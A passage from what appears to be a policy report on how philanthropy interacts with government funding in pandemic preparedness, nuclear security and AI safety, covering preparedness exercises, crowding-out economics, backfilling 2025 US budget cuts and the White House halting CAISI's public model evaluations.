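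NTI's exercise may have added some support for the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022, but it is very unlikely that the fund depended on it. Before NTI published its report in November 2021, an expert panel for the G20 had proposed a much larger fund of $10 billion a year, and COVID-19 had already convinced many governments that such a fund was necessary.

### Conspiracy theories

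Because Event 201 featured a coronavirus, many people online claimed that its organisers had predicted the pandemic or even planned it. The Johns Hopkins centre said in a January 2020 statement that it had made no prediction. NTI faced similar claims in 2022 because the fictional monkeypox outbreak in its exercise began in May 2022, the same month that a real one spread through Europe and North America.

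The coincidences are less surprising given that organisers choose diseases that experts already worry about, and coronaviruses had caused two deadly epidemics since 2002. But the theories reached the top of the American government when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in 2025. He had devoted a chapter of his 2021 book on Anthony Fauci to such exercises, presenting them as rehearsals for authoritarian control. His department includes the CDC and ASPR, the agencies that exercise organisers most want to persuade.

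Nobody can put a figure on this harm, but it could easily exceed the price of an exercise. One of Event 201's seven recommendations was to fight misinformation. Organisers could reduce the harm by publishing less dramatic footage, but the mock news reports and the public audience also make an exercise persuasive.

### Did governments lack information or money?

The US health department's own exercise, Crimson Contagion, helps answer this question because officials got the results without a donor or think tank. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, and the department estimated that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die. Its draft report in October 2019 described confusion about which agency was in charge, states struggling to get equipment, and too little money for the response. All three problems recurred within months, when COVID-19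 arrived.

Three months was too short to fix much, but officials had known about some of the gaps for far longer. They gave out most of the national stockpile's protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 masks, around 1% of what officials thought the country might need in a severe pandemic. The government lacked money for masks, or the will to spend it, and officials would have learned nothing new about the shortage from another exercise. The confusion over who was in charge was different, because a president could have resolved it at almost no cost.

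Dark Winter's organisers warned in 2001 that hospitals had no spare capacity and that federal and state authorities would clash. The government quickly solved only the vaccine shortage, which took a few contracts. Spare hospital capacity costs money every year and looks wasteful when there is no emergency. An exercise is therefore more likely to improve preparedness if it exposes a gap that a single purchase can fill and a real scare follows.

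Some information was missing, but mostly in the sense that particular leaders didn't know it. Keating said Dark Winter had shown him a threat to his state that he knew "nothing about". O'Toole told Pitt Med that a former deputy defense secretary who took part felt unsure of his decisions for most of the exercise because biodefense was so unfamiliar to him. Elections keep bringing in leaders with the same gaps, so there is a good case for repeating exercises even when the written lessons don't change.

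Governments can and do pay for that training themselves. After 2001, Lakoff notes, the CDC contracted the RAND Corporation to design and run exercises for public health departments across the country. In 2025 the WHO tested cooperation between more than 15 countries in Exercise Polaris, and Britain held a national exercise called Pegasus. Private organisers can more easily make their exercises public. Anyone could watch Clade X, whereas the health department marked its draft report on Crimson Contagion "not to be disclosed", and the public learned of it only when journalists obtained a copy in March 2020. A donor who wants that openness to change policy should probably also pay the organisers to keep briefing officials for several years, since nobody can know when the next scare will make officials listen.

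## Does government money drive out private giving, or attract it?

Government money can reduce private giving, which economists call crowding out, or increase it, which they call crowding in. The effect depends on who the donors are and what the government pays for. In laboratory experiments, a dollar of tax money displaces about 64 cents of voluntary giving on average, but studies of real donations find almost no average effect. There is little evidence that government money has crowded out donors in nuclear security, biosecurity or AI safety. In the clearest case of one source attracting the other, a foundation's grants led to an act of Congress.

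### Two donors and a tax

The theory starts with donors who care how much money a charity has but not who provided it. Suppose Ann and Ben have $90 each and support the same charity. Each wants the charity's total to equal the amount they personally have left. This follows if a donor's satisfaction equals their own spending multiplied by the charity's total. If both give $30, the charity has $60, each donor has $60 left, and neither wants to give more or less.

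Now the government taxes each of them $10 and gives the charity the $20. If they kept giving $30 each, the charity would have $80 and they would have only $50 each. Both therefore cut their gifts to $20, and the charity ends up with $60 again. The government's $20 has displaced exactly $20 of private money.

The economist Peter Warr worked out this result in the early 1980s, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised it. It holds even if the whole tax falls on Ann, but it has strict conditions, which Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review. The tax has to fall on people who give, and it must not exceed what they were giving. The same example shows what happens otherwise:

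| Tax spent on the charity | Ann gives | Ben gives | Charity's total | Private money displaced per tax dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $30 | $60 | – |
| $10 from each donor | $20 | $20 | $60 | $1.00 |
| $20 from Ann | $10 | $30 | $60 | $1.00 |
| $40 from each donor | $0 | $0 | $80 | $0.75 |
| $15 from people who give nothing | $25 | $25 | $65 | $0.67 |

Neither condition holds in nuclear security or biodefense. Nearly all the taxpayers who fund those budgets give nothing to the same causes, and the budgets are many times larger than the gifts. If donors in these fields regarded state spending as a perfect substitute for their gifts, they would stop giving, like Ann and Ben in the fourth row. They evidently still give, so they must think their money does something different or have other reasons to give.

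### Warm glow

The economist James Andreoni proposed one such reason. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) assumes that people also enjoy giving, which he calls a "warm glow", or give out of guilt or social pressure. Paying a tax does not produce the same feeling, so Ann would cut her gift by less than her $10 tax, and the charity would end up with more money. A donor who cared only about the warm glow would not respond to the government's contribution.

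Experimenters test this by taking money from a participant and giving it to the cause. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had burned. The students could give money for books, delivered by the Red Cross. The only other donor was a foundation that gave a fixed amount. The researchers then moved $6 from the student's budget to the foundation's gift. Students cut their own gifts by 97% of the $6 when the foundation's gift started at $4, almost what Warr's theory predicts, and by 82% when it started at $28.

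The drop fits Andreoni's theory, because a child who already has plenty of books gains less from another one, while the donor's warm glow is the same. But the evidence for the drop is fairly weak, since a difference that large would appear about 7% of the time by chance. The researchers also raised the foundation's gift without taking anything from the students, which is closer to the situation of a donor whose government spends other people's taxes. Students then cut their gifts by 64% of the increase at the low level and 42% at the high one.

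### What happens at real charities

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate a grant's effect on donations from that of whatever prompted the grant. A hurricane makes both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross, so the grant can look as if it attracted the donations. Abigail Payne, an economist who often works with Andreoni, tried to correct for this by using changes in state welfare spending to predict which charities would get larger grants. With this correction, her estimate of crowding out rose from about zero to about 50%.

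*Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2003) examines whether private giving falls because charities themselves cut back on fundraising. It covers 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations in the United States. An extra $1,000 in government grants led the arts groups to spend $265 less on fundraising and the social service groups $54 less.

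A larger study, *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011), uses the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. An extra $1,000 in government grants reduced a charity's private donations by $727, because the charity cut its fundraising. It spent $137 less on fundraising and lost $772 in donations as a result. Had it kept fundraising as before, donations would have risen by $45, so the grant itself did not seem to put donors off. Counting the money saved on fundraising, the charity gained only $410 from the $1,000 grant.

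The exact split is less certain than these figures suggest. In some versions of the analysis, donors' own reactions account for up to 30% of the crowding out. The sample also leaves out charities that never raise funds, and adding environmental and youth groups changed the results a lot. But *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) supports the general finding. It reports crowding out of nearly 100% among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, with 64% of it due to reduced fundraising. People who gave directly gave more after a government grant, and the losses came from events such as gala dinners.

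British lottery grants allow a cleaner comparison, because panels scored the applications and sometimes funded one charity while rejecting another with a similar score. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined over 5,000 applications from 2002 to 2005. The winners' total income rose, and there were signs that the grants attracted other income, especially at charities with incomes below £1 million. The grants usually paid for a distinct new activity, so the charity still had to find money for its existing work.

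If charities cause most of the crowding out, a government could prevent it by requiring them to keep raising money. Foundations have found such conditions hard to enforce. In 1978 the Ford Foundation gave Cornell University's Peace Studies Program a $500,000 endowment. In return, Cornell promised to add $250,000 and to pay the programme at least $30,000 a year from its own funds, but it never made the annual payments. In 2002 the MacArthur Foundation offered to pay for new university posts in science and security if the universities would fund them afterwards, but many universities used the money for existing posts.

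### Why do the averages differ?

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. In experiments, each extra dollar of government support reduced donations by $0.64 on average. In non-experimental data, it was associated with a $0.06 increase. About two-thirds of all the estimates showed donations falling as government support rose (crowding out), and a third showed them rising (crowding in).

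Part of the gap arises because participants in experiments know exactly how much the "government" has taken and given, and there are few other donors. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that most real donors have little idea how much public money a charity receives, and they doubt that a single crowding-out effect exists. Many of the real-world studies probably also have the hurricane problem, which would hide some crowding out. The $0.06 is therefore not a good estimate of what a grant causes, and the $0.64 applies to people who are unusually well informed.

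A comparison of 19 countries suggests that donors may also move between causes. *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2026) reports no link between government spending in a field and the amount people give to it. But where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to the environment, international aid and culture. This is weak evidence that the spending caused the shift, because countries differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that people have a fairly fixed sum to give away.

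### A handful of large funders

These studies are mostly about households and ordinary charities. Large foundations differ in some ways that make them more likely to withdraw when government money arrives, and in others that make them less likely to. A foundation's staff read budget documents and try to fund whatever will do the most good, so they resemble the well-informed participants in an experiment more than the typical household. But a foundation does not pay the tax that funds the government's work, and any money it withdraws from a field has to go to another cause.

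Suppose a foundation gives $100 million a year to ten equally important fields that have logarithmic returns and no other funders. It gives each field $10 million. The government then adds $5 million to one of them for the same work. The foundation now wants every field to have $10.5 million, so it cuts its own giving to that field to $5.5 million and gives each of the others an extra $500,000. Crowding out is 90% in that field but zero across all philanthropy, because the foundation still gives $100 million. A foundation that worked in only two fields would cut its giving to the government-funded field by $2.5 million, and one that worked only in that field would cut nothing.

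By this reasoning, Coefficient Giving, which works in about a dozen fields, should respond much more to government budgets than a specialist such as Sentinel Bio. But the response also depends on how much of the government's money pays for the same work as the foundation's grants. If only a tenth of the government's $5 million did, the foundation with ten fields would withdraw $450,000.

Research on how foundation and government money interact is rare, as de Wit and colleagues note, but there is a little evidence on institutional donors. An early version of *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* (Andreoni and Payne) attributes part of the crowding out to reduced giving by other charities, which in Canada include foundations. That fits the idea that professional funders notice government grants more than households do.

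Large gifts can also attract money to projects that are useless until a big fixed cost has been covered. Donors are reluctant to pay for a third of a building if the rest may never be funded. Andreoni describes how fundraisers, as a rule of thumb, try to secure about 30% of their target from a few large donors before they announce a campaign. A government or private grant can play the same role. Buffett's matching condition for the nuclear fuel bank, for example, assured each government that it would not be paying alone. This matters little for research grants, since each project is useful even if no others follow.

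Private money can also displace public money. Studies of American higher education have found that governments give less to universities that attract more donations. Such displacement is a particular danger in small fields, where a budget official can easily see that a foundation is already paying.

These fields have so few large funders that statistics can't show whether government money drives out private giving or attracts it. One foundation can change a field's total for internal reasons, as MacArthur did when it left nuclear security. It is more useful to look at whether government or private money came first, what the funder did in fields where the government had changed nothing, and whether the new money was added to existing giving or moved from elsewhere.

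### Nunn–Lugar and the end of the Cold War

In 1973 the Ford Foundation gave Harvard $3 million, which paid for a new centre on science and international affairs. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, worried that nobody was training the next generation of arms control experts. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Ashton Carter and other researchers at the centre studied what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Corporation of New York supported their work.

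Sam Nunn, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, already wanted to help the Soviet Union with American defence money. But in early November 1991, opposition in Congress forced him and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, to drop a $1 billion aid plan. On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and other experts to a meeting with Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Two days later Carter briefed a larger group of senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower plan that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. This became the Nunn–Lugar programme, now called Cooperative Threat Reduction.

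Government money followed philanthropic money here, and there are good reasons to think the philanthropy helped bring it about. The study addressed the same problem as the law, its author briefed the senators who voted on the law, and a similar group of lawmakers had rejected a broader plan weeks earlier. Carnegie may deserve only part of the credit, because Nunn was already looking for a way to act and the Soviet collapse was frightening enough by itself to prompt action. He might have found a narrower plan without the Harvard study, though probably not within two weeks. The $400 million also came out of the existing defence budget, so any estimate of Carnegie's leverage should subtract the value of whatever the Pentagon would otherwise have bought.

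Carter and William Perry, a Stanford professor who also took part in the meetings, later helped run the programme from the Pentagon. Ford and Carnegie had therefore supported both the research behind the programme and some of the people who spent the government's money on it, though a donor could hardly have planned this in 1973.

Foundation giving to security research fell during the 1990s, as government spending on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons grew. The Ford Foundation turned to social justice and education in the United States, and the MacArthur Foundation broadened its security programme to include subjects such as migration and sustainability. The new federal money gave them little reason to make these changes, because it did not pay for the university research they had funded. A more likely explanation than crowding out is that the end of the Cold War made the arms race look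 less urgent to donors and gave Congress a new problem to pay for.

The subjects foundations chose to keep funding also count against crowding out. MacArthur paid for a Harvard project on controlling nuclear material, while money became scarce for research on nonviolence and the ethics of war. If government money had driven foundations away, they should have withdrawn first from work on securing bomb material and kept funding subjects the government ignored. After 11 September 2001, both foundations and the Pentagon put new money into university research on security. A detailed count of grants by subject and year would test this much better than the total, which reflects too many unrelated decisions.

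### The Sloan Foundation's decade in biosecurity

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which mainly funds science and economics, began a biosecurity programme in 2000, when few other donors were interested. It spent tens of millions of dollars on the programme over about ten years. It supported the Johns Hopkins centre in its early years and, with NTI, funded a National Academies study of how to stop terrorists from misusing biological research. The study, published in 2004, called for a national advisory board on such research, and the health department set one up.

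Federal biodefense spending grew enormously after the 2001 attacks, and the Sloan Foundation ended its biosecurity programme around 2010. The timing could suggest that the government had taken over the work and Sloan's money was no longer needed.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. Sloan stayed for most of a decade after the surge, and much of its best-known work, including the National Academies study, dates from those years. Sloan also tends to end programmes after a set period. It was the main private backer of the Census of Marine Life, an international survey of ocean species that also began in 2000 and finished in 2010, without any comparable surge in federal spending. So Sloan would quite possibly have left biosecurity at about the same time even without the anthrax attacks. Sloan's internal papers might show whether officials discussed federal spending when they decided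 to leave, and whether they would have renewed the programme otherwise.

The attacks explain the federal surge much better than Sloan's money does. Federal and private money mostly existed side by side. Sloan did support some of the people and institutions the government turned to for advice. Federal vaccine contracts left policy research about as dependent on donors as before. Open Philanthropy evidently did not see federal spending as a substitute for its own, since it made large grants to the Johns Hopkins centre in 2017 and 2019.

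### Shared programmes in AI

Donors and governments have both greatly increased their spending on AI safety since 2019. As in the hurricane example, the two had a shared cause, because ChatGPT and its successors alarmed both donors and governments, so the increases don't show that government money attracted private giving. Two programmes in which they pooled their money allow a closer look.

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy opened a joint programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered about $20 million over two years for university research on making machine-learning systems safe. What Open Philanthropy's contribution achieved depends on what the NSF would have done alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each paid half:

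| What the NSF would have spent on this research alone | Total with the joint programme | Added by the donor's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |

In the first row the donor attracted the NSF's money, and in the second it gave alongside the NSF. In the last row the donor replaced the NSF, which could spend the $10 million it saved on other computer science. Open Philanthropy would presumably have given its own $10 million to AI safety anyway, so each row overstates the joint programme's effect by $10 million. After that correction, the programme would have added $10 million at best and could have left the field with $10 million less.

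The first two rows seem more likely than the third, because the NSF had no large programme devoted to this problem before. In 2026 it was paying for similar research through AI Forge, its programme with DARPA. That could be because the joint programme had built up interest inside the NSF, or because officials had become worried about AI for the same reasons as everyone else. Much better evidence would be records of what the NSF's computer science division planned to fund in 2023 before either it or Open Philanthropy approached the other.

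The Alignment Project, run by UK AISI, pays for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. It started with £15 million in July 2025 and now has over £27 million. Manifund lists Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the project's backers, along with the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Most of the growth came after the British government announced the project, which suggests that other funders followed the government. Donors have good reason to do this, because UK AISI has specialists who can judge proposals, and a small fund with about one full-time employee would struggle to hire its own.

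But several of the donors were already paying for AI safety research. If Schmidt Sciences put a hypothetical £2 million into the project and cut its own grants for similar research by the same amount, the pool would grow without any more research taking place. Manifund found no published amounts for individual backers, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. They would need to know how much each donor gave to the project and to other AI safety research, starting before 2025.

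UK AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so both companies have reason to want good relations with it. They might keep contributing to the research even if the government could easily pay for all of it, whereas a donor looking for neglected work would stop giving.

The £120 million that the British government promised UK AISI in October 2026 will provide a partial test of whether government money drives out private giving. Suppose some of it goes to the Alignment Project. If the project's donors then move their money to research that the institute does not fund, while giving at least as much to AI safety overall, that would be good evidence of crowding out within the project. If they cut all their AI safety grants at once, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a drop in the value of their shares.

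## Should philanthropy replace money that governments cut?

Backfill is private money that replaces government money after a cut. It makes most sense as short-term funding that keeps a trained team together until the government pays again. Donors could not have replaced most of what the United States cut from biosecurity in 2025, and Congress refused the largest cuts that the administration proposed for fiscal 2026. In AI safety, the main loss was CAISI's published model tests, which the administration halted in June 2026 and a donation would not bring back.

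### Which cuts took effect?

The administration asked Congress to cut the health department's yearly funding by over a quarter in fiscal 2026, to $84.0 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate appropriations committee approved $116.6 billion in July 2025, and the House committee approved $109.5 billion in September. The final law provided $116.4 billion, slightly more than the year before.

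Health research faced a deeper cut. The request for NIH was $28.8 billion, but Holohan, in *Final and Steady*, reports that Congress gave it $47 billion, 1% more than in fiscal 2025. The CDC lost $230 million, or 3%. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the administration wanted to cut science agencies, including the National Science Foundation, by between 24% and 57%. Congress refused, and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.85 billion, about $492 million more than the request. (Some of NIST's money is for local projects that members of Congress chose, so the difference is not all research.)

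| Cut | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's budget, to $28.8 billion | Congress | Refused |
| NIST's budget, to $492 million less than it received | Congress | Refused |
| CDC's budget | Congress | Mostly refused, with a 3% cut |
| BARDA's budget for fiscal 2027, by $396 million | Congress | Undecided in November 2026 |
| Moderna's $590 million award | Administration | Cancelled in May 2025 |
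| 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million | Administration | Wound down from August 2025 |
| 20,000 posts at the health department | Administration | Heavy losses, some dismissals reversed |
| USAID's work on outbreaks abroad | Administration | Mostly ended in 2025 |

Congress refused most of the cuts that needed its approval. Most of the cuts that took effect were ones the administration could make by itself, by cancelling contracts, dismissing staff and closing an agency. Restoring a budget does not reverse these actions. BARDA stopped funding the mRNA vaccine projects because of a policy decision, not a lack of money, since its budget rose slightly in fiscal 2026.

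HHS (2025) announced the end of the mRNA projects on 5 August. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that such vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections like COVID-19 and flu. The vaccines do protect poorly against mild infection after a few months, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death from COVID-19. His reason also leaves out their main advantage in a pandemic, which is that developers can design one within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. The department let a few final-stage contracts finish. Its list of cancelled projects also includes proposals from companies such as Pfizer and Sanofi that it had not yet funded, so it stopped less than $500 million of work already under way.

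The staff cuts are harder to count. Feller (2025), in *Moving Backward on Biodefense?*, reports that the health department planned to cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000 and that Kennedy ordered a 25% reduction at the CDC. In October 2025 the CDC sent layoff notices to about 1,300 more people, then withdrew 700 of the notices a day later. The CDC had lost at least 430 posts in global epidemiology and disease surveillance by the end of March. The fiscal 2026 law requires the department to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, but Holohan expects arguments over what that vague clause means.

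The White House budget office counted $1.16 billion in biodefense funding for USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in fiscal 2022. The administration cancelled most of the agency's programmes in early 2025 and moved the rest to the State Department that July. Some health work therefore survived, so the yearly loss is at most $1.16 billion. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that USAID had room for improvement but that some of its "real amazing work" had been "catastrophically cut".

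### The case for a bridge

Trained teams are hard to rebuild. An epidemiologist who loses her job may move to a company and not return, and her replacement will need years to get to know the laboratories and officials she worked with. If nobody collects samples from a region this year, more money next year cannot fill the gap, and analysts will find it harder to tell whether a later rise in cases is unusual. John Moulton of the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, a research group, warned Feller that cuts made without a strategy create "a void of institutional memory".

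The clearest evidence that philanthropy can cover a short gap in government funding comes from malaria. In parts of Africa, health workers give children preventive medicine during the rainy season, and they have to start preparing months earlier. When the United States froze its aid in 2025, GiveWell paid to keep the existing teams working, so that the campaigns could go ahead if American money returned by June. It funded preparations in six countries. American money returned in time in five, and GiveWell had to help pay for the campaign itself in only one.

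GiveWell also promised to cover some payments if the government did not make them. Such a guarantee is much cheaper than taking over a programme. If a donor guaranteed six programmes that cost $10 million each and only one needed the money, the donor would pay $10 million to keep all six on schedule, though it would need enough money to cover more of them if necessary. GiveWell believes its guarantees helped the campaigns take place, but says that deciding whether and when to pay took more staff time than many of its grants. This is GiveWell's assessment of its own work, and some of the campaigns might have found other help. Still, the case for paying early was strong because a campaign that misses the rainy season cannot make up for the delay later.

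Other donors set up emergency funds. Founders Pledge's *Our $3M Rapid Response to Vanishing Foreign Aid* describes one that raised over $3 million in just over a month. Unlock Aid's *How We Built a $2+ Million Bridge Fund When Washington Froze Aid* describes another that raised a little over $2 million. The second fund's organisers had raised nothing when they announced it, and they argue that moving quickly encouraged others to act.

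### The case against backfill

The most obvious problem is that philanthropy has too little money. The United States had been spending $12 billion to $15 billion a year on global health aid, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 3* (2025). The two emergency funds together raised enough to replace less than four hours of that spending. GiveWell had approved about $18 million in grants by late April 2025, and even the Gates Foundation's whole budget of about $9 billion would not have covered a year. Experts Feller interviewed said state governments can't fill the gap either, but California's legislators were debating a $23 billion bond to replace lost research money.

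A donor can do some good without replacing everything a government cuts, so the size of the cuts is a reason to be selective. But saving part of a programme can achieve nothing if the rest has gone. GiveWell's example is a country that has malaria drugs but nobody to hand them out. A donor who pays for one surveillance laboratory should therefore find out who will send it samples and who will act on the results.

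The government may also restore the money without a donor's help. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises funders, suggests that donors estimate the chance of this before giving, and says a first estimate can take only a few hours. It would have been easy in NIH's case. The Senate committee approved its health bill by 26 votes to three in July 2025, more than two months before the fiscal year began, and the House committee's bill was also far above the administration's request. A foundation that had replaced NIH's budget in advance would have paid for a cut that never happened. The votes did not help scientists whose grants the administration had already cancelled, because Congress could restore the agency's total without restoring those grants.

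Some people worry that replacing the money encourages cuts, because officials learn that somebody else will pay if they stop. Some studies support this concern, finding that universities with more private donations received less public funding. The concern seems less relevant to the cuts of 2025, because private funds of $2 million or $3 million were too small to influence a budget of billions. The danger is greater for a treaty office or a small laboratory, where one grant can replace the whole budget. A donor can reduce the danger by announcing an end date and paying for less than the full programme, but neither will help if the donor is known to extend its grants.

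Finally, some work needs a government's authority. A foundation can't order a quarantine. It can hire a dismissed CDC epidemiologist, but it can't give her the CDC's standing with the hospitals and state agencies that report cases to it. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Donors can give money to the WHO, but they can't rejoin it on the country's behalf, and Feller reports that American researchers may no longer reliably receive flu virus samples through the WHO's system.

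### A smaller replacement for Moderna's award

CEPI, the vaccine coalition, replaced some of the money lost in one large cut. Moderna had a $590 million federal award to develop mRNA vaccines against H5 bird flu and other pandemic threats. The health department cancelled the award in May 2025, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*. In December, CEPI (2025) agreed to invest up to $54.3 million in the final large trial of the H5 vaccine. Researchers have since given the first doses, and BioPharma Dive reports that they hope to enrol about 4,000 adults in the United States and Britain.

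CEPI's contribution is about 9% of the cancelled award. It could be so much smaller because it pays for only one vaccine, and mainly for that vaccine's late-stage trial. Early trials had already gone well, and Moderna can also use data from a trial of its seasonal flu vaccine to seek a licence. If the vaccine passes the late-stage trial, it will be much closer to use in a pandemic.

CEPI's money also came with different terms. If regulators license the vaccine and a flu pandemic begins, Moderna will reserve 20% of its capacity for making the vaccine to supply poorer countries at affordable prices. CEPI therefore changed who would get doses, as well as copying the American programme at a lower price. But nearly seven months passed between the American decision and CEPI's, and Moderna might have paid for the trial itself or found another partner. Governments also supply most of CEPI's budget,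 so much of the replacement money came from other countries. Even a licensed vaccine would need a buyer, and if the American government doesn't want mRNA vaccines in its stockpile, neither CEPI nor a foundation is likely to buy enough for the whole country.

### Pay for the programme or campaign for it?

A donor can also spend money on persuading the government to resume funding. Suppose the government stops funding a programme that costs $10 million a year and does $30 million worth of good. A donor with $10 million could keep it running for a year. Or they could spend $1 million on a campaign to persuade Congress to restore the money for the following year, and the other $9 million on different grants that also do $3 of good per dollar.

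If the campaign works, the programme does $30 million of good, but the government has $10 million less for something else. If that something else would have done $10 million of good, success is worth $20 million. Let p be the increase in the probability of restoration that the campaign causes. In millions of dollars, the two options are equal when

30 = 27 + 20p

which gives p = 0.15. The campaign is the better choice if it raises the chance of restoration by more than 15 percentage points, for example from 50% to 70%.

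All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Break-even if Congress restores one year | Break-even if it restores three years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 points | 5 points |
| The government's $10 million would otherwise do $20 million of good a year | 30 points | 10 points |
| The donor's other grants do only $2 of good per dollar | 60 points | 20 points |

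The last row shows that a campaign's low cost matters little if the donor has no good use for the other $9 million.

So far the example assumes that the programme can restart after a year without loss. Suppose instead that the team breaks up without bridge funding, that rebuilding it reduces the benefits of three restored years by $20 million, and that there is a 50% chance of restoration without a campaign. The break-even point then rises from 5 points to 32.5, because bridge funding, unlike a campaign alone, protects the value of a later restoration.

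Once the bridge is funded, though, spending another $1 million on the campaign is worthwhile if it raises the chance that Congress restores the money by more than 5 percentage points. A donor who can afford both may want to do both. The worry about rewarding the cut is that the bridge could make Congress less likely to restore the money. In this example, the bridge would be no better than the donor's other grants if it lowered that chance from 50% to about 33%.

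A campaign's effect is hard to estimate. If Congress was already 90% likely to save NIH's budget, no campaign could have added more than 10 percentage points. The mRNA projects had much lower odds, which left more room to help, but restoring them would have meant changing Kennedy's mind or getting Congress to overrule him, and $1 million might not have raised their odds by even one point. American law also generally stops private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, so some of the campaign money would have to come from individuals or from charities that may lobby within limits.

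### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI doesn't fit the example, because Congress kept its budget at $10 million. What CAISI lost was its leaders and its freedom to publish.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November AP reported that CAISI still had no permanent head. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

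In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop releasing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. CAISI kept testing models internally. The order asked companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By August the White House had a framework for these tests but had not published it. It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

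A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model finds weaknesses in computer systems could help an attacker. But CAISI could leave out the dangerous details and publish its overall findings. Without any public findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are any good or whether officials ignored them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs resources to recruit testers who could easily earn more at a company, according to FedScoop. He is probably right, but better-paid testers would still need permission to publish. AP reports that some people think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. Those ties could also make its private advice more influential, while giving the White House more control over what the public learns.

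Congress could change this by law. The pending bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish, but would not by itself guarantee that CAISI publishes its findings. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public, lasting framework for testing models. A donor who wants CAISI's findings back in public would do better to support work on such a law than to offer CAISI money. Coefficient Giving already funds public discussion of the problem as the main funder of Transformer, which argues for a stronger CAISI and discloses the funding.

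### Can independent evaluators stand in?

Donors can pay independent evaluators to replace some of what CAISI published. One of CAISI's tasks is to evaluate foreign models, and many of the leading Chinese ones are open-weight, which means their developers have released the parameters and anyone can download and test the models. A nonprofit with enough computing power and skilled staff can therefore do much of this work without anyone's permission.

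Closed models are harder for outsiders to evaluate, because a company can let customers use a model while hiding its internal reasoning, its safeguards and unreleased versions. Evaluators need the company's agreement to see these. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation, but AP points out that such companies can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. METR and Redwood, for example, needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

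Evaluators testing AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, also need access to the full record of an agent's actions, not just its finished answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that a test might show an agent had booked the right flight but miss a huge mistake it made along the way. A company may not want to share this record because it contains customers' data or reveals how the system works.

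CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, so private evaluators are not at much of a legal disadvantage. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has to follow CAISI's advice. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the restrictions, so a future administration could easily give its findings more weight. It can also more readily work with agencies that hold secret information about biological and nuclear weapons. Without access to that information, which money alone cannot buy, a private evaluator may be unable to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

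A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would strengthen the position of outside evaluators by requiring the leading AI companies to have a licensed auditor, though the companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would license the auditors. The evaluators would then depend on the agency whose work they were supposed to replace, and an administration that controlled CAISI could favour auditors it liked.

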